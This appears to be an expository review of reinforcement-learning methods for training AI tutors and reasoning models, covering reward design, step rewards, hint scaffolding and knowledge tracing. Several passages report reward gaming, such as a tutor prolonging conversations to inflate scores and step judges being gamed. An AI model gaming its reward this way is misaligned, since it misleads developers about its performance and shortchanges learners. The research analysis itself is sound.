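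One of the judge's prompts covered how much the tutor revealed, and the other covered problems such as long messages, dominating the conversation and unnatural phrasing. Neither covered whether the tutor's mathematics was correct, so errors could lower the reward only if they led the student to a wrong answer.

The test also makes Google's LearnLM hard to assess, because it lets the student reread the tutor's words and so favours tutors that say more. The student tutored by LearnLM improved by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leakage too strictly to help students who need direct guidance. That may be so, but the test's bias could also explain the small gain.

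Although the tutors learned to respond more like teachers, training also did little to help them locate a student's mistake, the skill on which coaching most depends. On MathTutorBench, a set of tests of tutoring ability, a learned reward model rated the untrained Qwen's guidance above a human teacher's in 37% of cases, and the λ = 1.25 tutor's in 57%. But the score for locating mistakes fell from 0.39 to 0.35, while a version that had only imitated accepted conversations scored 0.45. *Sherpa* also reports a decline on this skill, from 37.1% for its base model to 30.3% for its own tutor and 18.7% for a version trained with the method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. The reward in that method has no term for diagnosing mistakes, and a general prompt to "check that step" may help a simulated student about as much as a precise one.

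No human learner took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would learn more from the trained tutor. Even the simulated student didn't learn in the usual sense, because its weights never changed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems.

### Testing the student on a different problem

A successor from the same university changes the test. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that the earlier reward and its penalty pull against each other because telling raises the solve rate. Their method, EDUARDO, tests the student on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. A program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with a placeholder, so that during the test the student sees only what it wrote itself. If the student does better than before, the gain is

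gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A student that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. This puts hard and easy problems on the same scale.

A tutor trained on the gain alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though the answer to one problem is no use on another. It produced the same simulated gain as a tutor that didn't, so telling no longer increased the reward. As the rule from Reflection's engineers would predict, a reward that was neutral about telling didn't remove a behavior the model already had.

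Macina and colleagues therefore add two conditions. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution or make the remaining work trivial. A conversation that fails either condition gets a fixed penalty, however much the student gained. The calculator conversation should fail both conditions, and "2+3=?" should fail the second. Telling the student the answer no longer raises the gain, so the penalty does not have to be balanced against it, and one setting worked for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

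After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor pressed students to justify a step more than twice as often, although the reward did not explicitly include justification. This is promising for coaching because asking for a reason is a good way to expose an error. Training also preserved the tutors' scores for diagnosing mistakes, unlike in the two cases above.

The masked test hides the tutor's words but not the student's repetition of them, so a tutor could still raise the gain by getting the student to copy out a general method. A language model can use whatever is in its notes, whereas a person who copies out a method may not be able to apply it an hour later.

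### Judging more than the answer

*PEARL* uses a more detailed judge, a reward model that reads the whole conversation and scores it on eight dimensions: accuracy, leakage control, completeness, mental load, Socratic guidance, encouraging students to monitor their own thinking, adaptation and emotional support. If the tutor stops before the lesson is complete, all eight scores are zero. This prevents the tutor from scoring well on leakage control just by saying very little.

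*PEARL* computes an advantage for each of the eight scores separately and then averages the advantages, because averaging the raw scores would let whichever varied most dominate the training. In an outside model's evaluation, the score for leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5. The general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4 with only an instruction to tutor Socratically, so a developer with access to a strong model may not need special training to control leakage.

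Reinforcement learning also taught the model to score higher by prolonging conversations. Their average length grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and the scores for guidance and adaptation rose with it. Longer conversations offer more opportunities for good teaching, but a student may find them slow. *PEARL* therefore penalises extra turns. It rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, then lets extra turns lower the score only as far as the bottom of its band. A long conversation rated 0.9 can fall towards 0.8 but never below a short one rated 0.7. With the penalty, conversations averaged 6.9 rounds. Guidance scores from *PEARL*'s own reward model fell from 93.3 to 88.6, while its scores for accuracy and leakage control rose.

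This depends on how often the reward model agrees with teachers. It chose the same conversation as experienced teachers in 82% of 300 pairs. They agreed 94% of the time when one conversation was clearly better and 69% when the two were close. Close pairs are probably common in training, because it compares several conversations by the same tutor about the same problem.

### Which turn deserves the credit

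A coach responds many times before the result is known. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave every tutor turn in a conversation the same advantage, as *PEARL* does. Suppose the tutor's second turn exposes the learner's error with fractions and its fifth confuses her, but she still solves the problem. Training makes both turns more likely. Over many conversations, confusing turns like the fifth should appear more often among the failures, so further training tends to correct the misplaced credit, but this takes a lot of data.

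*Sherpa* uses a checker to read each of the tutor's messages and block any that reveals the final answer. The simulated student never sees a blocked message, and the turn gets no share of the final reward. *Sherpa* then compares what remains with the same turn in other conversations about the problem. This penalizes the turn that leaks the answer, but all the accepted turns in a conversation still share the same final reward, regardless of how useful each one was.

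*Sherpa*'s results don't show that this screening makes a better tutor. Its students reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 52.7% when the tutor was trained with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method. But most of *Sherpa*'s students accept help only in a preferred style, such as a comparison of alternatives, and its tutor had been trained to find out which style a student wanted. When the tutor was trained on students without preferences, accuracy was only 52.0%.

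Another approach measures progress after every turn. *TRACE* (2026) does this for search agents, models that look things up over many steps. A fixed model estimates how likely the correct answer has become after each search, and the credit for a turn is

credit = value after the turn − value before it

In failed attempts, crediting each step with the change in value it produces can pick out the step where an agent lost an answer it already had. For tutoring, the value could be the student's chance of solving the problem. If that chance started at 0.2 and was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 after three successive tutor turns, the second turn would get a credit of 0.4 and the other two would get zero.

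This would be a real improvement, but it could go wrong in two ways. If the tutor's question in the first turn led the learner to doubt her 2/8, and the second turn only helped her fix it, the first turn gets no credit for diagnosing the error. And if the value is measured on the same problem while the learner can still see the tutor's words, the turn that states the answer will produce the largest jump. With either flaw in the measure, more precise credit would teach bad habits more effectively.

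Adak and colleagues describe the trade-off in their survey. Frequent rewards are easier to learn from but easier to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy and depend on the simulated student. Some of the work they review estimates a turn's contribution by simulating how the conversation might continue. This could give the diagnostic question proper credit if the simulated student reacts as a person would.

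### Step rewards when the model is the learner

When the model is the learner, its reasoning trace is the attempt. A reward for the final answer is like a coach who says only "right" or "wrong" at the end. If a model tried small cases, wrote 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/8 and ended with the wrong formula, the reward would penalize the sensible first step along with the bad addition.

A process reward scores the steps instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum,

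process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where each r scores one step in light of the problem and the steps so far. The best-known early work is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by Lightman and colleagues in 2023. They released PRM800K, a data set for judging individual steps, and showed that such judgements can improve mathematical reasoning.

Rewarding each step is closer to coaching than rewarding only the answer, but a score can mark 2/8 as a bad step without showing that the problem was the denominators. If step rewards are summed and harmless steps each earn a little, a model can also raise its total reward by writing more of them, much as *PEARL*'s tutor did by prolonging its lessons.

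### Rewarding the expert's next step

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), from Google Cloud and UCLA, introduces a way to score steps without training a judge. It addresses problems so hard that a small model fails every attempt, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Using fine-tuning instead, on expert solutions to the paper's 1,000 difficult problems, made the model worse.

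They split each expert solution, written by DeepSeek-R1, into its numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, thinks privately, and writes the next step. A program compares this with the expert's version:

reward = 2M / T

M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps. The reward is 1 for identical steps, 0 for steps with nothing in common, and −1 for a response in the wrong format. A model that can't solve the whole problem can still get one step nearly right, so its attempts receive different rewards and training can proceed.

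The comparison measures similarity of wording, which is only loosely related to mathematical correctness. If the expert's step is "x = 12", the wrong step "x = 13" scores 0.83 in a character-by-character comparison, while the correct step "12 = x" scores 0.5. Such mismatches are less extreme for longer steps, but the reward is still higher for steps that look like the expert's.

VentureBeat reports that the method still outperformed other methods by an average of 3.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, or 3.7% when followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. A model trained this way resolved 14.8% of software tasks, a 74% relative improvement over a model fine-tuned on examples.

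This resembles coaching because the model gets feedback at every step. But each exercise starts from the expert's earlier steps, not the model's own, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Deng and colleagues also found that giving the model the title of the next step improved its performance. This is scaffolding, because the expert has decided what to do next.

If the private thinking is left unrewarded, the model can develop its own style of reasoning. This also avoids the direct pressure that rewards for the steps of a visible reasoning trace put on the text people read to find out how a model reached its answer.

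### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much to trust step rewards. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that models that judge steps have improved mathematical reasoning more than models that judge only final results, but are harder to build. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a step judge is a learned model that can be biased or gamed, whereas a check on the final answer is hard to fool when the checker is sound. It treats the usefulness of step rewards as settled and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of final-answer checks.

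The simplest answer is to mix the two. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares several weights λ in

reward = λ · process reward + (1 − λ) · outcome reward

Here λ is the share of the reward given to the steps, and the final answer gets the remaining 1 − λ. Suppose one trace has steps that score 0.9 but a wrong answer, and another has steps that score 0.5 and the right answer. At λ = 0.1, the wrong trace earns 0.09 and the right one 0.95. At λ = 0.9, they earn 0.81 and 0.55. Above about λ = 0.71, the wrong trace earns more, so a model can gain more by writing steps the judge scores highly than by solving the problem.

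Attaching a condition to the reward can prevent this, but adjusting its weight can't. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards the quality of reasoning about code only when the final program is correct. Macina and colleagues' conditions for tutors serve a similar purpose. The survey also describes PRIME, which infers step rewards from final results, so no one has to label the steps. Its rewards therefore reflect what tends to lead to a right answer rather than what a teacher would call a good step.

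When a task has no simple answer key, some developers use rubrics. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models for medical reasoning by judging each step against the criteria that apply at that point, such as whether it is faithful to the evidence found so far. It then compares the step with the model's other steps in similar situations. This is the closest of these rewards to Collins and colleagues' demand that feedback concern a specific event. It works partly because the judge can read the evidence. A judge scoring a tutor would need the same access to what the learner knows.

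## Scaffolding: support that is withdrawn as skill grows

Collins and colleagues describe scaffolding as cooperative problem solving in which the student should take over as much of the work as possible, as early as possible. Scaffolding is meant to fade, unlike ordinary help, which can go on indefinitely.

One of their examples comes from reciprocal teaching, where pupils take turns asking a question about a paragraph. When a pupil can't think of one, the teacher works up a ladder of prompts:

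1. She waits to see whether the pupil can form a question alone.
2. If he can't, she suggests starting with "Why" or "How".
3. If that doesn't help, she suggests a simple "Why" question about the character in the story.
4. If he is still stuck, she asks a question herself and has him put it into his own words.

On each higher rung, the teacher does more of the pupil's work for him, but even the top rung leaves him something to do. She moves up only when the pupil is stuck, so he gets the support he needs "but no more". As he improves, she stays lower on the ladder, until she only monitors the discussion and offers an occasional hint.

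### More help after failure, less after success

Dennen traces the term "scaffolding" to a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross. They studied a tutor who helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor left as much as possible to the child and adjusted the help after each success or failure. Wood and his colleagues later made this a general rule, which they called contingency, that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success.

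Under this rule, fading needs no schedule. An improving learner succeeds more often than she fails, so she gets less help, and she gets more again if she meets a harder problem.

But learners can exploit the rule by continuing to fail until the teacher gives them the answer. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, cite research on this "hint abuse", in which learners use help to get answers without trying to understand them. A human teacher may notice, but a tutoring program that applied the rule mechanically would reveal the solution bit by bit.

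### When help gets in the way

Unneeded help can also harm a learner who isn't trying to exploit it. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues used the name "expertise reversal effect" for the finding that guidance which helps beginners can hinder more skilled learners. A worked example saves a beginner a long search for a solution, but someone who already knows a method has to read the steps and reconcile them with her own approach, which takes attention and teaches her little.

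In the earlier sum of fractions, giving a learner the first three totals helps if she doesn't know where to start. But if she has already noticed that each term splits into 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the hint makes her put aside a good idea to look for a pattern she doesn't need. Dennen passes on the remark that builders don't put up scaffolding to work a few feet off the ground.

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the problem of how much help to give learners the assistance dilemma, a phrase Macina and colleagues later used as the title of their paper on training tutors. As Phan and colleagues summarize it, too little help can leave learners stuck, while too much can reduce their effort, encourage shallow processing and weaken transfer to new problems. The right amount differs between learners and should fall over time for each one. For this reason, Collins and colleagues say scaffolding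 requires an accurate diagnosis of the student's current skill.

### Why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails

Diagnosing a learner's skill is much easier when the learner is a model. Developers can have it attempt a problem eight times, count the successes, and repeat the measurement after every few updates. The attempts don't affect one another because the model has no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a pupil's first attempt can influence the second.

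Developers also have a reason to offer help when all eight attempts at a problem fail, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the learning cliff in *Scaf-GRPO*. It removes the hardest problems from training, although they could have taught the model the most.

Suppose the developers add part of a solution to the prompt and four of the eight attempts succeed. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The model can then learn from the problem again.

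Phan and colleagues cite work by Manu Kapur and others suggesting that struggling with a problem first can prepare a learner to understand the explanation that follows. A person can therefore gain something from eight failures if someone then explains the solution, but a model trained only on the correctness of its answers can't.

### Giving the smallest hint that works

Zhang and colleagues used a sequence of prompts much like the reading teacher's. For each problem, a stronger model prepares three kinds of hints: the key concept, a plan for the solution, and a concrete calculation step. For the sum of fractions, these might be "look for terms that cancel", "write each term as a difference, then add them up", and the identity 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When every attempt at a problem fails, the program tries the hints in that order until one leads to a correct solution. This solution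 replaces one of the failed attempts, so the rewards in the group vary again.

The model gets no hints during the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from unfamiliar answer formats or skills that are still developing, and it gets past these without help. A good teacher also holds back when a student can get past a difficulty alone.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints, compared with 45.2% after ordinary GRPO. *Scaf-GRPO* highlights a 44.3% relative gain on AIME 2024, but that contest has only 30 questions, and the model answered 13 correctly instead of 9.

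The model being trained can write its own hints instead of getting them from a stronger model. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) takes this approach and adds hints only to problems that the model never solves unaided.

### Keeping success near one half

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, adjust the length of the hint to reach a chosen success rate. They derive the best rate from a limit on how much a model can learn from one update. If the model solves a problem with probability a, the update can lower the loss by at most about

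a(1 − a) / 2β

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The numerator is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. It is largest, at 0.25, when a is one half. At a = 0.1 it is 0.09, about a third as much, and it vanishes when the model always fails or always succeeds. The factor π(1 − π) in the rate equation from Reflection's engineers has the same form.

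Li and colleagues got worse results when they aimed for success rates above or below 50%. This is evidence that 50% is best in practice, which a ceiling on learning doesn't prove by itself.

Their method, SEELE, works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem with a hint, which is the opening part of a written solution.
2. A program fits a curve relating the share of the solution revealed to the success rate.
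3. The program uses the curve to choose the share that should give 50% success, and the model makes eight more attempts with that hint.
4. After four such rounds, the algorithm updates the model on all 32 attempts, and the program saves the last hint length for the next time the problem comes up.

The curve comes from item response theory, which test designers use to describe how people of different ability answer questions:

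success rate = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(p + μ)))

Here p is the share of the solution revealed, b is the chance of succeeding by a guess, k controls how sharply success rises as the hint grows, and μ is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the problem. If guessing never works, b is 0 and the success rate is 50% when p = −μ. A model with μ = −0.6 therefore needs 60% of the solution to succeed half the time. If training raises μ to −0.3, it needs 30%, and at μ = 0 it needs no hint. The hints shrink as the model's ability rises, so nobody has to schedule the fading.

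Li and colleagues trained on about 22,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all eight attempts. After training with hints of adjusted length, a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 34.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 24.2% after ordinary GRPO. The best fixed hint length gave 31.7%, so most of the gain came from having a reasonable hint, and adjusting its length added the last 2.5 points. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already specialized in mathematics improved less, from 55.7% to 59.0%, as one would expect if the stronger model needed less help.

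This evidence doesn't justify a 50% target for human tutors. The target follows from how the algorithm uses rewards of 0 and 1, and a pupil who fails every other problem may give up. Dennen points out that scaffolding also serves to keep learners from getting stuck in feelings of failure.

### Taking the hint away

A model can learn to depend on hints if they never fade. Phan and colleagues tested this in a small simulation in which a learner made a series of decisions before giving an answer. When it trained with the full solution always in view, its accuracy on hard problems fell to 1%, the level of chance, once the solution was removed. They saw a milder version of this in a real model that answers questions about images. When it trained with full hints, its reward rose quickly while its answers shrank to a few tokens because it was copying, and it did poorly on new problems without hints.

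Their own method follows the contingency rule almost exactly. It divides each solution into N pieces, and g is the number of pieces revealed:

- If every attempt at a problem fails, g rises by one on the next pass through the problems, up to N.
- If any attempt succeeds, g falls by one, down to zero.

The attempts that count here are made without a hint, so unassisted performance controls the help. With K such attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the expected change in g is

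2(1 − p)^K − 1

when g is between the two limits. For K = 4, this becomes negative once p exceeds about 16%. The method therefore starts to withdraw help much earlier than SEELE, which keeps giving hints until the model can solve the problem about half the time.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method that used hints. But training made only three passes through the problems, so help on any one problem could rise and then fall at most once. The result is better evidence for offering help after failure than for withdrawing it gradually.

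*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested withdrawal more directly. A stronger model scores the steps of each solution by importance, and the most important ones become hints. The program then removes the hints on a fixed schedule, starting with the least important. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 55.5% on six benchmarks reached 62.6% with this schedule and 60.8% when it kept its hints throughout training. Withdrawal therefore accounted for 1.8 of the 7.1 points gained. The kind of hint mattered more. Revealing the first quarter of each solution instead gave 60.4%, and revealing the first half gave 56.5%, one point above the starting score.

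Fang and colleagues used a fixed schedule because an adaptive one would require continuously evaluating the model's mastery of each problem, which they thought would take too much computation. SEELE suggests that this evaluation can add little computation, because the same attempts can both measure the model's ability and train it. Li and colleagues estimate the increase at about 0.55%.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the hint in the prompt when a model trains on a solution it found with help. Phan and colleagues remove the hint and train the model to write the solution as if unaided, because they expect that keeping it would make the model dependent. Zhang and colleagues leave the hint in, and their model still improved on tests without hints. Dependence probably has more to do with how often hints appear. Zhang and colleagues gave a hint only when every attempt had failed, and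 then only the smallest one that worked, whereas the learner in the simulation always had the full solution.

### Changing the problem instead of the hint

A teacher can also keep the work manageable by choosing an easier task, which Collins and colleagues treat as separate from scaffolding. The apprentice tailors Lave studied first made drawers, which have straight seams and few pieces, and only later made blouses, which have curves, pockets and collars.

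*STRETCH the Boundaries* applies this idea to models, although it calls the part that chooses the problems a "Scaffolder". One model alternates between writing problems and solving them. As the writer, it earns

reward = (p(1 − p))^α

where p is the share of eight attempts that succeed and α sets how sharply the reward peaks. The peak is again at 50%, so problems should get harder as the solver improves.

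Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31.6% to 63.6% on one set of operations research problems and from 10.5% to 55.0% on another. The best competing methods reached 62.4% and 54.1%, so aiming for a 50% success rate added little. The reward is also the same whether the model fails half its attempts because a problem is usefully hard, because it is badly worded, or because the judge is unreliable. Hints don't share this weakness, since they leave the original problem and its answer unchanged.

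### What developers can train a tutor to do

When the model is the teacher, developers can use the methods described so far to train several parts of scaffolding, including the size of a hint. They could measure a hint's size by how much it improves a student model's success. For example, a hint that raises success from zero to four out of eight is smaller than one that raises it from zero to eight. A tutor could then learn to produce hints of a requested size. The measurement would be only approximate for people, since a step that is obvious to the student model may baffle a beginner.

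Developers can also train a model to give help in order, from concept to plan to calculation. Example conversations can show a tutor following this order, and a judge can check that the tutor moved to the next level only when the learner was stuck. Developers can even train the contingency rule (more help after failure, less after success) within a single conversation, because the transcript shows when the learner failed or succeeded.

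The most familiar part is the limit on how much of the answer is revealed, since penalties for answer leakage already enforce one. Such a limit still allows tiny questions, such as the request to halve 50 in the output of Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor. Dennen, drawing on the psychologist Barbara Rogoff, warns against dividing a task so finely that learners no longer see how their work contributes to the whole.

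### Why fading needs a reward over time

All of this concerns the help a learner needs now, but a hint that is right in the first week can be wrong in the fourth. A reward on a single response can't capture this change if it depends only on the current exchange.

Suppose two learners with different tutors work on new series problems every week for four weeks. The first tutor gives the same large hint each time, and the learner solves 90% of the problems every week. The second tutor gives smaller hints each week, and the learner solves 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. In the fifth week, without a tutor, the first learner solves 30% and the second solves 60%. If a tutor's reward is the sum of the weekly success rates over the first four weeks, the first tutor gets 3.6 and the second gets 3.0, so training favours the first tutor even though its learner does worse alone.

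A penalty for large hints wouldn't produce fading, because it would shrink every hint, including the one the beginner needed in the first week. The penalty can set a level of help, but fading requires that level to change from one occasion to the next.

If the tutor has a record of earlier sessions, a judge could compare today's hint with last week's and reward the smaller one. That would teach the tutor to reduce its help, but not when to do so. If the help went too soon or stayed too long, this shows only in what the learner can do afterwards. The reward therefore has to span the whole series of sessions:

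reward = unassisted performance after the last session − unassisted performance before the first

The formula has no term for fading. This is an advantage, because a tutor trained on it would learn to withdraw support only if doing so helped, and could find the best pace itself.

Such a reward would be hard to collect. Someone has to choose when to give the final test, and the timing can greatly affect the score. In a pilot study of reciprocal teaching, poor readers' scores rose from 15% to 85% over about 20 sessions, had fallen to 60% six months later, and returned to 85% after one more session. GRPO also needs several outcomes from the same starting point, but a learner can't return to that point and repeat a month of lessons eight times. Developers could compare different learners instead, but they would need many of them, because learners differ in many ways besides their tutor.

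Simulated students can repeat a month of lessons any number of times. However, the student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment had fixed weights, so it would be no more skilled in the fourth week than in the first, apart from any notes it could still read. With such a student, withdrawing help lowers success during the lessons and can't raise unassisted performance afterwards, so training would never reward fading.

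A student model that was still in training would avoid this problem, and existing methods for teaching models already use one. A tutor could choose hints for that model and be rewarded when the model later solved problems without them. Each reward would require a training run, though, and the pace that suited a Qwen model might not suit a child.

Developers may do better to control fading with a separate program than to train the tutor to do it. In SEELE, a short program sets the length of each hint, so no model has to learn to fade. A tutoring product could use a similar program to record the learner's unassisted attempts, set the level of help for each session, and pass that level to the tutor as an instruction. The tutor would then need to learn only how to give a hint of the requested size, which a reward on a single response can teach. The program would still have to estimate how well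 the learner can do alone, and a person can't attempt the same problem eight times without remembering the earlier tries.

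## Judging a learner's competence from a conversation

A learner has often had help from her tutor by the time she answers a question, so a right answer may not show what she could do alone.

Nobody observes competence directly. A teacher infers what a pupil could do alone from answers, mistakes and hesitations. A language model has to make the same inference from less evidence, usually just the text of the conversation. The claim that "a model can't observe a growing competence" is true of human teachers too if it means only that competence has to be inferred. The stronger version is that the conversation contains no evidence of whether the learner is improving, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell. How far this is true depends mainly on how much help the learner had.

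### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs were estimating competence long before language models could hold a conversation. The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It divides a subject into small skills, such as adding fractions, and assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it. Each skill has four probabilities:

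- p(L): the learner has the skill.
- p(T): a learner who lacks the skill picks it up at the next chance to practise.
- p(G), the guess rate: a learner who lacks the skill gets the answer right anyway.
- p(S), the slip rate: a learner who has the skill gets the answer wrong.

After each answer, the program revises p(L) by Bayes' rule:

p(L | right) = p(L)(1 − p(S)) / [p(L)(1 − p(S)) + (1 − p(L)) p(G)]

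p(L | wrong) = p(L) p(S) / [p(L) p(S) + (1 − p(L))(1 − p(G))]

It then allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill while practising:

new p(L) = p(L | answer) + (1 − p(L | answer)) p(T)

Suppose a learner has a 0.3 chance of knowing how to add fractions, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. She adds 1/2 and 1/6 correctly without help. Leaving p(T) aside, her chance of having the skill rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.05. Three right answers in a row, counting this one, would raise it to about 0.98.

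*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes tutoring programs that kept setting problems until the estimated probability that the student had learned each skill in a section reached 0.95. In one study, 25 students worked through part of a programming course this way, and 56% of them scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group that solved only the required problems.

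The program slightly overestimated how well students would do on the last test, predicting 86% correct when they got 81%. Corbett and colleagues found no sign that students had forgotten the material or stopped trying. They argue that some had learned rules that worked only inside the program. For instance, a student could choose an operation by checking which skills the on-screen display hadn't yet ticked off as mastered, and the estimate didn't account for this hint.

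### What help does to the evidence

Now suppose the tutor tells the learner to put both fractions over 6 before she answers, and that with this hint people who lack the skill succeed 90% of the time, as often as people who have it. Her right answer then gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3, so the estimate doesn't change. A wrong answer wouldn't change it either, because both groups also fail equally often.

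The weight of a right answer is the ratio

p(right | has the skill) / p(right | lacks the skill)

Without help, people with the skill are 4.5 times as likely to answer correctly as people without it (0.9/0.2). With the hint, both groups are equally likely to succeed, so the ratio is 1. A smaller hint that let half of the people without the skill succeed would give a ratio of 1.8, and a right answer would then raise the estimated probability that the learner has the skill from 0.3 to about 0.44. The more a hint helps people who lack the skill, the less a right answer shows about whether a learner has it. This matters for fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, which depends on knowing who could have succeeded without the hint.

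A program that ignored hints would take three helped answers as mastery and withdraw support too early. But according to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a course page, only the first attempt at each item matters, and programs usually count a request for help as a wrong answer. If a learner checks a hint out of caution, her estimated mastery then drops from 0.3 to 0.05, and she gets more support than she needs.

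Setting the guess rate correctly doesn't solve the problem either. With a guess rate of 0.9 and p(T) of 0.1, the estimate would still pass 0.95 after 26 helped answers, right or wrong, because the formula assumes that learners improve with practice. The program would therefore report growth even if the answers showed none.

In Corbett and colleagues' programs, students began each step alone and asked for help if they wanted it. Help is harder to separate from the question in a conversation. Asking "How much is $50 divided by 2?" tests whether the learner can halve 50, but it also tells her what to calculate.

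Good scaffolding makes success an even poorer guide to a learner's improvement. If a tutor gives more help after failure and less after success, the learner's success rate will stay roughly level as she improves, and her progress will show in how little help she needs.

The amount of help a learner needs can be useful evidence of competence. In *Addressing the Testing Challenge with a Web-Based E-Assessment System*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger studied a program that gave middle-school pupils past questions from a Massachusetts mathematics test. Pupils who got one wrong had to work through it in smaller steps, with hints on request. Among 417 pupils, the share of original questions they got right explained about 57% of the variation in their scores on the real test. Adding measures such as hints, attempts and time raised this to 66%. Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which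 a test that counted the hints pupils needed correlated at 0.60 with how much they later learned, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary test.

So a success with help is still evidence of competence if someone knows how much the help was worth. In that program, every pupil tried the question alone first, and all pupils could get the same prewritten hints in the same order. Similarly, SEELE, the method that adjusts hints for models in training, can estimate a model's ability from helped attempts because it records what share of the solution each hint revealed. A chatbot that writes new hints each time has no such record. Its developers would have to sort hints into levels and find out how often people without the skill succeed with each level of help.

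### What the conversation leaves out

Asking learners whether they understand is an unreliable way to judge their competence. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. The quality of students' answers was the best guide to how well they did in the course, while the quality of their questions helped only marginally. Students' replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. Students are poor judges of what they know, and some may say yes to avoid seeming rude or slow.

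A longer record would help, but a language model's weights don't change during a conversation. Unless the product carries information from one session to the next, the model has no record of the learner's earlier work. It may then judge her present skill quite well, but it can't detect that the skill has grown.

Even if everything is saved, someone still has to find the relevant part and interpret it. In their survey of tutoring systems, Adak and colleagues mention LongTutor, a project that treats finding the evidence, diagnosing the learner and adapting the teaching as separate tasks. They also warn that if a system divides the subject into the wrong skills, its estimates can be consistent with one another and still be educationally wrong.

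Learners also practise and forget away from the screen. Corbett and colleagues' model has no term for forgetting, so once it counts a skill as learned, the estimate stays the same after a month's holiday. In high schools, they found that pupils at neighbouring computers helped each other, which could be good for learning but made the estimates less valid. A pupil at home can get the same kind of help from a parent or another chatbot.

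Training usually doesn't include a later test of the learner, so nobody finds out whether a tutor that withdrew a hint had judged the learner's competence correctly.

### Whether models respond to what the learner does

A language model may not use evidence of a learner's competence even when it has that evidence. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a tutoring program while a parent helped. They gave three language models a description of each moment and asked what the parent should say. They then removed one piece of information at a time: the child's correct steps, the incorrect steps, the suggested next step, the program's hints or the skills involved. A model that was adapting to a piece of information should change its advice when that information was removed.

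Across 1,350 responses, only one of the 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, which occurred when Llama3-70B no longer saw the child's errors (p = 0.035). This result is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about one like it in every 20 comparisons. Borchers and Shou conclude that models barely adapt in the way established tutoring programs do.

But the study doesn't show that the models ignored the child's mistakes, because its test was extremely demanding. It compared pairs of responses to the same moment, one with the information and one without, against random pairs, which mostly concerned different moments. A model's advice could change a lot when the errors were removed and still be more like its original advice than its advice about another equation. Eleven of the 15 p-values were above 0.9, as one would expect if this happened often. GPT-4o and Llama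 3 are also old models by now.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, used a more direct method. They took real conversations about middle-school science and wrote alternative student messages for the same point in a lesson, such as a right or wrong answer, or a statement of understanding or confusion. A judge model then scored the replies of 15 language models.

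All 15 models did better at confirming right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.95 for confirming and 0.48 for correcting. SocraticLM, a version of GLM-4-9B that its developers had trained for teaching, scored only 0.14 for correcting, while GLM-4-9B itself scored 0.41. Part of the gap between confirming and correcting comes from the scoring. A reply got full marks only if it stated outright that the answer was wrong, and half marks if it merely implied this, as a coach would by asking whether 2/8 is more than 1/2.

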